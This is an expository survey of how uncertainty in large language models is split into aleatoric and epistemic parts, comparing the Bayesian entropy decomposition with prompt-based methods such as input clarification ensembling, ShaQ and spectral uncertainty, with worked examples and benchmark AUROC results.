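# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Large Language Models: Do the Prompting Definitions Match the Bayesian Ones?

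## The Bayesian split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that measures how much to trust each prediction. Researchers in the field commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more training data tends to shrink it. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is aleatoric, since watching more rolls does not help anyone predict it. Uncertainty about whether an unfamiliar die is loaded is epistemic, and a few hundred rolls would settle it.

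Researchers who work with large language models also use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for quantities they compute by changing the prompt. The Bayesian definitions don't involve changing the prompt. Whether the two usages still refer to the same quantities depends on exactly what the Bayesian formula measures.

### A language model as a distribution over answers

A large language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, together written θ, which training sets to particular values. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability for every possible next token. To generate an answer, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities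 of its tokens. So for a given prompt x and parameters θ, the model defines a distribution p(y|x,θ) over possible answers y.

Entropy puts the spread of such a distribution into one number:

H(Y|x,θ) = −Σ p(y|x,θ) log₂ p(y|x,θ)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and Y stands for the answer before anyone has seen it. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely answers, 2 bits for four equally likely answers, and 0.469 bits for a 90/10 split between two answers.

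For free-text answers, entropy over strings counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the answers mean the same thing, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do. The usual fix is semantic entropy. A researcher samples several answers to the same prompt and groups two together when each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges. The researcher then sums the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten samples are ten different sentences, nine naming Paris and one naming Lyon, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, over strings but only 0.469 bits over meanings. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers and does not by itself separate it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In the formulas below, Y can stand for either the wording of an answer or its meaning.

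### What the formula holds fixed and what it varies

Bayesian statistics treats θ itself as unknown. A prior distribution expresses which parameter values are plausible before training, and the training data D turn it into a posterior, p(θ|D), which favours the values that fit the data. With neural networks the posterior seldom settles on one value. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, stress that the data typically underspecify these networks: many settings of the parameters perform well and still differ in what they predict on new inputs. A Bayesian prediction therefore averages over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability:

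p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The entropy of this averaged prediction, H(Y|x), is the total uncertainty. (It depends on D as well, which the notation leaves out.) The standard decomposition splits it in two:

H(Y|x) = E_θ[H(Y|x,θ)] + I(Y;θ|x)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. It is the entropy of each plausible model's own prediction, averaged over the posterior, which is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain on average if we learned the right parameters. The second term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It is the number of bits by which learning the right parameters would reduce, on average, our uncertainty about the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the average reduction in our uncertainty about the parameters from learning the answer.

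The input x is the same in every term, so the decomposition does not involve rewording the question, adding to it or asking what its writer meant. Only θ varies, and the epistemic term is entirely the effect of varying it.

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible models for a yes-or-no question. One gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. If both models give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because finding out which model is right would not help predict the answer. The table adds three more cases.

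| First model, "yes" | Second model, "yes" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same averaged prediction, 50/50, but three different splits between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so sampling from the average alone cannot tell them apart. The formula can also miss errors. If every plausible model gives the same wrong answer with certainty, all three quantities are zero, because they measure spread and disagreement, and reflect error only to the extent that it comes with spread or disagreement.

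Many writers call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" and epistemic uncertainty "reducible". Gal avoids those names because a more precise instrument can lower aleatoric uncertainty too. A writer who calls some uncertainty irreducible therefore needs to say which action fails to reduce it. In the Bayesian usage, that action is collecting more training data of the same kind.

### How the formula acquired its labels

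The mathematics behind the split is older than the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces the epistemic term to Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments, where it measures how much we should expect to learn about an unknown quantity from an experiment.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put this mutual information into the form now in use. Active learning means choosing which examples a person should label so that a model learns the most from the fewest labels. They wanted the example whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over the model's parameters. This is hard to compute directly because the parameter space may have very many dimensions, and every candidate example needs a new posterior for each label it might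 receive. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could compute it from the entropies of the predictions instead, by subtracting the average entropy from the total entropy. The result is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, which means those predictions disagree, so they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

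Houlsby and colleagues called the two terms "observation uncertainty" and "model uncertainty" rather than aleatoric and epistemic. They already had the practical reason for separating them. An older rule selects the example with the highest total entropy, and in classification it can keep selecting examples from noisy regions where another label gives the model very little information.

Gal's thesis connected this to deep learning and to the newer terms, describing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as combining into predictive uncertainty. It shows how to estimate the mutual information with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units of a network. Leaving dropout on at prediction time yields a slightly different network on each pass, and Gal interprets these networks as approximate draws from the posterior. An example with pictures of dogs and cats contrasts passes that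 all return 50/50 with passes that return "dog" with certainty half the time and "cat" with certainty the other half, as in the second and third rows of the table. (The thesis prints the entropy in these cases as 0.5; in bits it is 1.) Gal also fitted networks to a noisy straight line, using between 10 and 10,000 data points. As the data grew, the epistemic part fell and the estimate of the noise became more accurate.

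Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, did much to spread the vocabulary, although they split the variance of a numerical prediction rather than its entropy. Their network outputs an estimate and a noise level. The aleatoric part is the average noise level over sampled weights, and the epistemic part is the variance of the estimates across the same samples. When such a system labelled the pixels of street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty rose on pixels that were hard to interpret, including those of a footpath that the model failed to segment.

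Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) use the entropy formula with both labels, aleatoric and epistemic, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They also tested whether the split improves active learning. Two learners used the same kind of model, but one chose examples by epistemic uncertainty and the other by total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, the researchers compared the log-likelihood each model gave to unseen data (higher is better). On a problem where the noise varied with the input, choosing by epistemic uncertainty scored −1.79 and choosing by total uncertainty scored −1.92. On a simulated control problem with more complicated noise, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together, the scores were about the same, −2.04 and −2.06.

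*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) reports a similar near-tie on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To reach 5% error, the mutual information rule needed 335 labelled images, the total entropy rule 355 and random choice 835. Another rule, which uses only the probability of the most likely class, needed 295. Clean handwritten digits probably contain little label noise for the split to remove. Separating the two parts helps when noise is uneven across inputs, but the benefit can be negligible elsewhere.

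Papers differ on whom they credit with joining the labels to the formula. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* credits Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, while Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite Depeweg and colleagues. Both recent papers also dispute that the labels fit. Still, most researchers mean this formula when they refer to the Bayesian split, and the prompting literature adapted it.

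### AUROC and calibration

Papers on language models mostly use two tests for an uncertainty score: whether it ranks cases in the right order and whether its numbers are right.

The usual ranking test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If the aim is to detect errors, wrong answers are the positive cases. Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

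Grünefeld and colleagues used AUROC to test whether changes in a model's uncertainty as it writes out its working predict a correct final answer. With the small model Qwen 2.5, their method reached 0.807 on school arithmetic problems but 0.519 on a set of logic puzzles, barely better than guessing. An AUROC describes how well an uncertainty score performs on a particular task, so a good result on arithmetic doesn't guarantee one on other tasks.

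AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. Calibration depends on their actual values. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, point out that calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can still be well calibrated.

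The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends somewhat on the bin boundaries. The ECE can also be low for a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

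Neither calibration nor AUROC directly measures the Bayesian split. If the confidence comes from the averaged prediction, the first three rows of the table above all have a confidence of 50%, so calibration tests can't distinguish them. AUROC can compare the aleatoric and epistemic scores, but only after someone has decided which cases count as positive, such as wrong answers or ambiguous questions.

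### Deep ensembles and the cost of retraining

All of this presupposes a posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Two common approximations are dropout and the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The ensemble method trains the same network several times on the full training set, five times by default, with different random starting values and a different random data order each time. It then averages the predicted probabilities. Those two sources of randomness proved enough to make the networks usefully different.

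Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles, originally proposed as a non-Bayesian alternative, are a way of doing Bayesian averaging. In their experiments, ensembles came closer to the Bayesian prediction than standard Bayesian approximations did. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the underlying assumption that the true posterior can be replaced with equal point masses, one at the solution found by each training run. The integral over θ then becomes an average over M networks. Total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. The table above shows this calculation for M = 2.

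The approximation is coarse because, with M networks, the epistemic part can never exceed log₂ M bits. Five networks therefore cap it at 2.32 bits, however uncertain the parameters remain after training. In practice, few people require a true posterior. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) defines the mutual information for any model with a distribution over its parameters, including ensembles, and notes that researchers often use it where the learning is not Bayesian.

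Wilson and Izmailov describe ordinary training, which produces a single network, as Bayesian inference with the whole posterior concentrated at one point. The epistemic term in the formula is then zero, because there are no other models whose predictions could differ. All the spread in one language model's answers to one prompt therefore counts as aleatoric, even if it arises because the training data barely covered a fact. This classification follows from having only one model and is not evidence that more data could not help.

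Doing better requires several models, and an ensemble of five requires training five times. This is inconvenient for a small image classifier but rarely practical for a large language model, because even one training run is very expensive. Researchers outside the company that built the model often cannot obtain its parameters, and so cannot retrain it either. Grünefeld and colleagues state that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models on this scale. For the epistemic part, they instead approximate the variance version, using how steeply the probability of an output changes when the parameters change slightly. They applied this method, which requires access to the parameters, to models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

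Varying the prompt requires neither retraining the model nor access to its weights, because one trained model can answer many versions of the same question. The decomposition into total, average and difference works for any collection of predictions, however they were produced. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) applies it to predictions from different clarifications of the question, rather than from separately trained networks as in a deep ensemble, and acknowledges that the resulting epistemic term "diverges from the traditional definition".

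## Treating ambiguous questions as aleatoric uncertainty

Hou, Liu and colleagues presented input clarification ensembling at ICML 2024, in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from input ambiguity. A question is ambiguous in this sense if it has more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different answers. Their standard example is "Who is the president of this country?" Even a model that knew every president in the world couldn't answer confidently, because the question doesn't name the country. Separating ambiguity from ignorance is useful because a user can reword an ambiguous question, while a model that lacks the facts needs more training or extra information in its prompt.

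### The procedure and the formula

The method needs a clarifying model and an answering model, and one model can do both jobs. The clarifying model reads the question X and writes a set of clarifications, each of which should fix one reading, such as "This country refers to the US." If the question is already clear, it should reply that no clarification is needed. The answering model then answers each clarified question several times. (X⊕C stands for the question X with the clarification C attached.) A language model groups the answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy, which gives each answer a probability. Averaging these probabilities across the clarifications gives a pooled prediction, q(Y|X), whose entropy splits in two:

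H(q(Y|X)) = I(Y;C|X) + E_C[H(q(Y|X⊕C))]

The mutual information I(Y;C|X) is the disagreement term, which measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another. The last term is the average entropy remaining after a clarification is added.

Hou and colleagues use the same formula as the Bayesian decomposition, with clarifications C in place of the parameters θ. However, they reverse the Bayesian labels, calling the disagreement term aleatoric and the average entropy epistemic.

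The argument for the swap is that the two kinds of ensemble have different purposes. Training pushes every network in a deep ensemble towards the true distribution of answers, so disagreement between the networks reflects what they have failed to learn. Clarifications are meant to remove ambiguity, so if predictions differ from one clarification to another, the difference reflects the question's original ambiguity.

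Suppose the clarifying model offers two equally likely countries for the president question, the US and France. For each country, the answering model gives the right name with probability 0.9 and one wrong name with probability 0.1, and the two wrong names are different. The pool contains four names with probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, for a total entropy of 1.469 bits. Each clarified prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the remainder is 0.469 bits. The disagreement term is the other 1 bit, which is exactly the information gained by learning which country the user meant. The table shows variations of this example.

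| Clarifications | Answering model | Total (bits) | Disagreement, "aleatoric" | Remainder, "epistemic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US or France | Right 90% of the time | 1.469 | 1 | 0.469 |
| US or France | Always right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| US or France, date still open | Knows every president, splits evenly between two dates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| US or France, on one of two dates | Knows every president | 2 | 2 | 0 |
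| US or France | Names the US president both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows matter because the original question specifies neither the country nor the date, as Hou and colleagues point out. If the clarifications specify only the country, the ambiguity about the date stays in the remainder and counts as epistemic, even though this model has nothing left to learn about presidents. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on how thorough the clarifying model is. In the last row, the model does not respond to the clarification, and a plainly ambiguous question scores zero on every measure.

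Hou and colleagues say that the remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty only if input ambiguity is the "sole source of aleatoric uncertainty". A question about the next toss of a fair coin breaks this condition. It has only one interpretation, yet a good model's remainder is 1 bit, and no further knowledge would lower it. They admit that their reading of the remainder is not the traditional one and say that they mainly aim to measure the aleatoric term. The paper's experiments fit this aim, since they concern the disagreement term and the total and make little use of the remainder.

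### Where the ambiguous questions come from

To test the disagreement term, someone has to decide which questions are ambiguous. Most of the experiments use the dataset from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from an existing collection called Natural Questions. (Strictly, AmbigQA is the task and AmbigNQ is the dataset, but later papers tend to call both AmbigQA.) Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they minimally edited the question for each answer so that only that answer would be right.

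One of the questions asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The ambiguity is apparent only to a reader who knows that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%), as with the film's release, followed by an unclear property (27%), such as whether an episode count includes a special episode, and unclear names (23%). An item could have more than one cause.

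The labels are useful but noisy. Min and colleagues compared the answer lists of two workers who had annotated the same questions independently, and found an F1 score of only 60.8 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missing and surplus answers). A second stage, in which another worker checked and merged the lists, improved the labels, and the researchers' own answers agreed with the checked ones at 89.0 F1 on a sample of 50. In the training set, one worker annotated each question and nobody checked the result. Only 47% of its questions were labelled ambiguous, and Min and colleagues suspect that single workers missed some readings, so a question labelled unambiguous may have a second reading that nobody found.

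Unambiguous questions can also be mistaken for ambiguous ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. By this rule, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are capitals of different Georgias, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. When they relabelled AmbigNQ questions this way, 206 that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous became unambiguous, including one about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, whose listed answers are a peak, a state and a country. The disagreement term can also be high for such questions. If the clarifying model rewrites the Colosseum question as "in which city", "in which country" and "on which continent", the answers all differ and the term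 reaches log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, even though the Colosseum's location is undisputed.

Hou and colleagues built a second dataset, AmbigInst, for ambiguous instructions. They had ChatGPT generate task descriptions and kept 15 ambiguous ones, with 214 inputs. For example, "Sort the names alphabetically" comes with a list of actors but doesn't specify whether to sort by first name or surname, and "Organize the files by date" comes with both creation and modification dates. They discarded inputs for which every reading gave the same answer. For the unambiguous half, they took 10 tasks from an existing collection, such as adding numbers and making nouns plural, and reworded them to remove any ambiguity, which brought the dataset to 364 inputs. The ambiguity is much more obvious than in AmbigQA. The clear tasks are also different kinds of task from the ambiguous ones, so a score could separate the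 two groups partly because the clear tasks are easier.

### The original experiments

A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gave 10 answers to each input at a temperature of 0.5, which allows moderate randomness. Hou and colleagues drew 200 questions from AmbigQA and measured how well each score ranked ambiguous questions above unambiguous ones.

The disagreement term reached an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. It reached 0.671 when they came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on AmbigQA's clarifications in under ten minutes. Semantic entropy computed on the original question scored 0.549, and asking GPT-3.5 for the probability that the question was ambiguous scored 0.550. Counting the distinct answers to the original question did slightly better, at 0.576. With AmbigQA's human clarifications, the disagreement term rose to 0.898. That last figure is a ceiling rather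 than a fair comparison, because the clarifications and the ambiguity labels come from the same annotations. It does show that the quality of the clarifications limits the method more than the formula does.

On AmbigInst the disagreement term scored 0.813, against 0.660 for semantic entropy, and 0.967 with the reference clarifications.

Semantic entropy does badly on AmbigQA because a model that reads an ambiguous question often settles on one reading and answers it consistently, so its answers show little spread. Clarifications make the other readings explicit. But the clarification method also had more help in the comparison. GPT-4 received 16 similar questions as worked examples for each question it had to clarify, and it could declare a question clear, which sets the disagreement term to zero. Part of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4's judgement of which questions are ambiguous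 rather than from the entropy calculation.

The paper also reports a comparison with "Deep Ensembles", but this ensemble was one GPT-3.5 with five different sets of worked examples in its prompt, not a set of separately trained networks. Its aleatoric term scored 0.536, close to guessing, and averaged 0.13 for ambiguous and unambiguous questions alike. Hou and colleagues mark the ensemble with an asterisk and explain that varying the examples can't accurately represent uncertainty about the parameters. The result is therefore evidence about varying examples in a prompt, not a test of the Bayesian definition. Nobody ran an ensemble of separately trained language models, so we don't know how one would do.

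A further check was to clarify the questions twice. If the first round removes the ambiguity, there should be little left to clarify in the second, and the disagreement term did fall sharply on both datasets. But the same model did the clarifying in both rounds, so this mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself. If it missed an ambiguity in the first round, it would probably miss it again in the second.

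### The total and the remainder

Hou and colleagues separately tested whether total uncertainty is higher when the model's answer is wrong. On 200 questions from Natural Questions, total uncertainty detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.704 for the model's own stated confidence, 0.697 for the ensemble of prompt examples and 0.638 for semantic entropy. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, total uncertainty scored 0.897, barely ahead of the ensemble at 0.883 and semantic entropy at 0.882.

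For these tests, the clarifying model wrote paraphrases instead of clarifications. Paraphrases keep the meaning of a question, so any disagreement between the answers to them shows sensitivity to wording, which has little to do with ambiguity. The tests also used only the sum of the two terms, so any other way of dividing the same total would have scored the same.

The total that the formula splits is the entropy of the pooled prediction, which can be very different from the entropy of the model's answers to the original question. Asked for "the president of this country", a model might name the US president every time. Its answers would then have zero entropy, while the pool in the worked example has 1.469 bits. The experiments show a gap even with paraphrases. On the Natural Questions items that the model answered correctly, the pool's mean entropy was 0.58, twice the 0.29 that semantic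 entropy gave for the original question. On the items it got wrong, the figures were 1.18 and 0.56. Some of this gap may be a sampling effect, since an entropy estimate from only ten answers tends to be too low and the pool contains more answers. But the method is also designed to create extra spread.

No experiment tested whether the remainder measures missing knowledge. A direct test would use questions with human clarifications and check whether the remainder is higher for the clarified questions that the model gets wrong. Hou and colleagues instead give individual examples. In one, GPT-3.5 struggled with a clear question about a royal proclamation, and the remainder was high.

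Their treatment of refusals makes the missing test more important. If every answer to a clarified question amounts to "I don't know", they assume the clarification was invalid and drop it, so that reading adds nothing to either term. If only some of the answers are refusals, they spread the refusals' share evenly over the other answers in order to raise the epistemic term. This works when there are several different answers. But if six answers out of ten name the same person and four are refusals, that person receives all the probability and the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten answers had named that person.

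### Reruns on newer models

Later researchers have used input clarification ensembling as a baseline, so results now exist for a range of newer models. None of these results matches the original 0.717 on AmbigQA.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.635 with Phi-4 as the answering model and 0.595 with Llama 4 Maverick. The extended version (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) also covers three sizes of Qwen-3, with scores between 0.563 and 0.653. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) covers four more models. Its results table includes an ensemble of prompt examples, like the one in the original paper, and the paper's own method, ShaQ.

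| Answering model | Clarification ensembling | Ensemble of prompt examples | ShaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.658 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.646 | 0.626 | 0.636 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.642 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.554 | 0.648 |

With GPT-4, the wide gap that the original experiment found between clarifications and prompt examples has almost disappeared. Two scores that need much less compute did as well as either. Counting the distinct answers to the unclarified question and checking how often the model repeated its first answer both gave 0.609.

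The reruns changed the clarifications as well as the models, so they don't show that better models made the method worse. Lee, Yoon and Lee used three clarifications per question, with five answers each, and gave the clarifying model three fixed worked examples, whereas the original used 16 examples chosen to resemble the question. Walha and colleagues used GPT-4o with detailed instructions and no worked examples. With only 200 questions, about half of them ambiguous, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so most of the differences between individual models and methods in these tables could be chance. The average AUROC across nine reruns is harder to dismiss. At about 0.62, it is better than guessing but far too low for a dependable detector of ambiguity.

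Lee, Yoon and Lee also tried AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Linguists had marked the pairs where different readings lead to different verdicts. On a balanced set of 150 pairs, ShaQ scored higher than clarification ensembling with all three models: 0.777 versus 0.554 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.720 versus 0.507 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 0.765 versus 0.513 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

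ShaQ's overall score is the same mutual information between answers and clarifications, so the formula can't explain the difference. ShaQ generates the clarifications differently. One model picks out the ambiguous phrases in the input, such as "the bank" in a story about a man who walks into one. Another writes alternative meanings for each phrase, and the answering model responds to every combination. ShaQ then divides the mutual information among the phrases using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each phrase gets credit for the average drop in entropy from clarifying it, across all the sets of other phrases that might already be clear, and the credits add up to the total mutual information. This shows the user which phrase to reword. For defining uncertainty, it matters more that the same formula gave 0.554 or 0.777 on the same data with the same model,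 depending on where the clarifications came from and how they were written.

Lee, Yoon and Lee rename the two terms "input-induced" and "remaining" uncertainty, although they still treat the first as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. They describe the second as a proxy for the model's irreducible uncertainty, under much the same assumption that led Hou and colleagues to call it epistemic. The second term has therefore been interpreted as both irreducible (traditionally aleatoric) and epistemic uncertainty, which is a good argument for the neutral names.

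### What counts as a clarification

If the clarifications matter this much, it is odd that the early work never defined them. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, supply a definition, using the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They set three requirements:

- A clarified question must have exactly one correct answer.
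- That answer must also be a valid answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it changes the subject.
- Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as one.

Each requirement prevents a particular error in the formula. If a clarified question still has several correct answers, the remaining ambiguity is counted in the remainder, as in the president example with the date left open. A clarification that changes the subject adds disagreement unrelated to the original question. Duplicate clarifications distort the weights. If two of three clarifications specify the US and one specifies France, a model with perfect knowledge produces 0.918 bits of disagreement instead of 1.

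When all three hold, and the answering model has all the relevant knowledge, the remainder is zero and the total is all disagreement. Most models lack some of that knowledge, and Tang and colleagues' main point is that the ambiguity in the world, meaning the set of all correct answers to a question, differs from the ambiguity for a particular model, meaning the correct answers that this model can give. A model that has only learned about the 2016 film might answer "Scarlett Johansson" under both clarifications, which makes the disagreement term zero. If it learned about the 1967 film through further training, the term would rise to 1 bit. More training data would then have increased a quantity called aleatoric uncertainty, even though the question hadn't changed.

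One could reply that this is the right behaviour for a practical tool, since a model that can give only one answer has no choice to offer the user. Tang and colleagues take roughly this view. They label a question as ambiguous for a model only when the model can give at least two of the question's correct answers. They tested whether four existing scores, including the disagreement term, detect this ambiguity, and most performed close to chance. Their own method prompts the model to list plausible answers and write a clarification for each. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again after reading the clarification. The number of answers kept was the best detector overall.

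They also adapted clarification ensembling to produce a list of answers, and compared the list with the correct answers that each model could give. On 100 carefully checked questions, the F1 score rose from 39 out of 100 with Qwen3-4B to 78 with GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at finding and answering the different readings of a question, even if a single entropy score reflects that ability poorly.

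Other researchers use the label without the formula. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) treats aleatoric uncertainty in medical question answering as underspecification in the question, and detects it with a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The classifier separated ambiguous from clear questions almost perfectly. The method does not average over models, examples or clarifications, so "aleatoric uncertainty" here means ambiguity.

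### Spectral uncertainty

Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either equivalent or different. "Extremely high" and "somewhat high" go into different groups, so the entropy is as large as if the answers had been "extremely high" and "low". Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but replace the groups with degrees of similarity, and call the result spectral uncertainty.

The clarifying model writes up to 10 clarifications, and the answering model samples 10 answers for each. A separate model then turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A kernel function converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical answers.

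The similarities between all N answers form an N × N table, or matrix. Dividing it by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N are never negative and add up to 1. They therefore behave like probabilities, and one can compute an entropy from them:

H_VN = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

This is the von Neumann entropy from quantum physics. For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues that matter are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers are completely different (s = 0), the entropy is 1 bit, and if they are identical (s = 1), it is 0, as with groups. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.469 bits, so near-synonyms add a little uncertainty rather than a full bit or none.

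To split this entropy, Walha and colleagues prove a general result. Take any measure of spread H that is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions always scores at least as high as the average of its parts. Then for any variable W that the answers depend on,

H(pooled answers) = average of H over W + a gap that is never negative

The gap measures how much the distribution of answers changes with W. With ordinary entropy it is the mutual information, and with von Neumann entropy it is the Holevo information. If W is the model's parameters and H is ordinary entropy, we get the Bayesian decomposition, in which the gap is epistemic. Walha and colleagues let W be the clarification and call the gap aleatoric and the average epistemic. They note that Hou and colleagues "diverge from this standard decomposition", but follow them. The proof takes two lines and holds whatever W stands for,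 so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one set of labels.

Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could ask for a team or a player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" when asked for a team and "Yogi Berra" when asked for a player, each clarified prediction has zero entropy, so the average entropy is also zero. The gap between the total uncertainty and this average, which they call aleatoric, therefore equals the total.

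They compared the gap with the disagreement term of clarification ensembling on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst. GPT-4o wrote the clarifications for the two models in the main paper. The AUROC scores for detecting ambiguity were as follows.

| Answering model | AmbigQA, clarification ensembling | AmbigQA, spectral | AmbigInst, clarification ensembling | AmbigInst, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
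| Phi-4 | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 0.563 | 0.599 | 0.672 | 0.741 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.762 |

On AmbigQA, the improvement is small except with Phi-4, and there is none with the largest Qwen-3 model. The gains on AmbigInst are much larger and appear with every model. Extra sampling doesn't explain Phi-4's improvement on AmbigQA. Spectral uncertainty used 57 answers per question on average, but when Walha and colleagues gave semantic entropy 57 answers, its score rose only from 0.533 to 0.550. In their setup, spectral uncertainty took 32 seconds per question, compared with 140 seconds for clarification ensembling. Semantic entropy with its usual 10 answers took 4 seconds.

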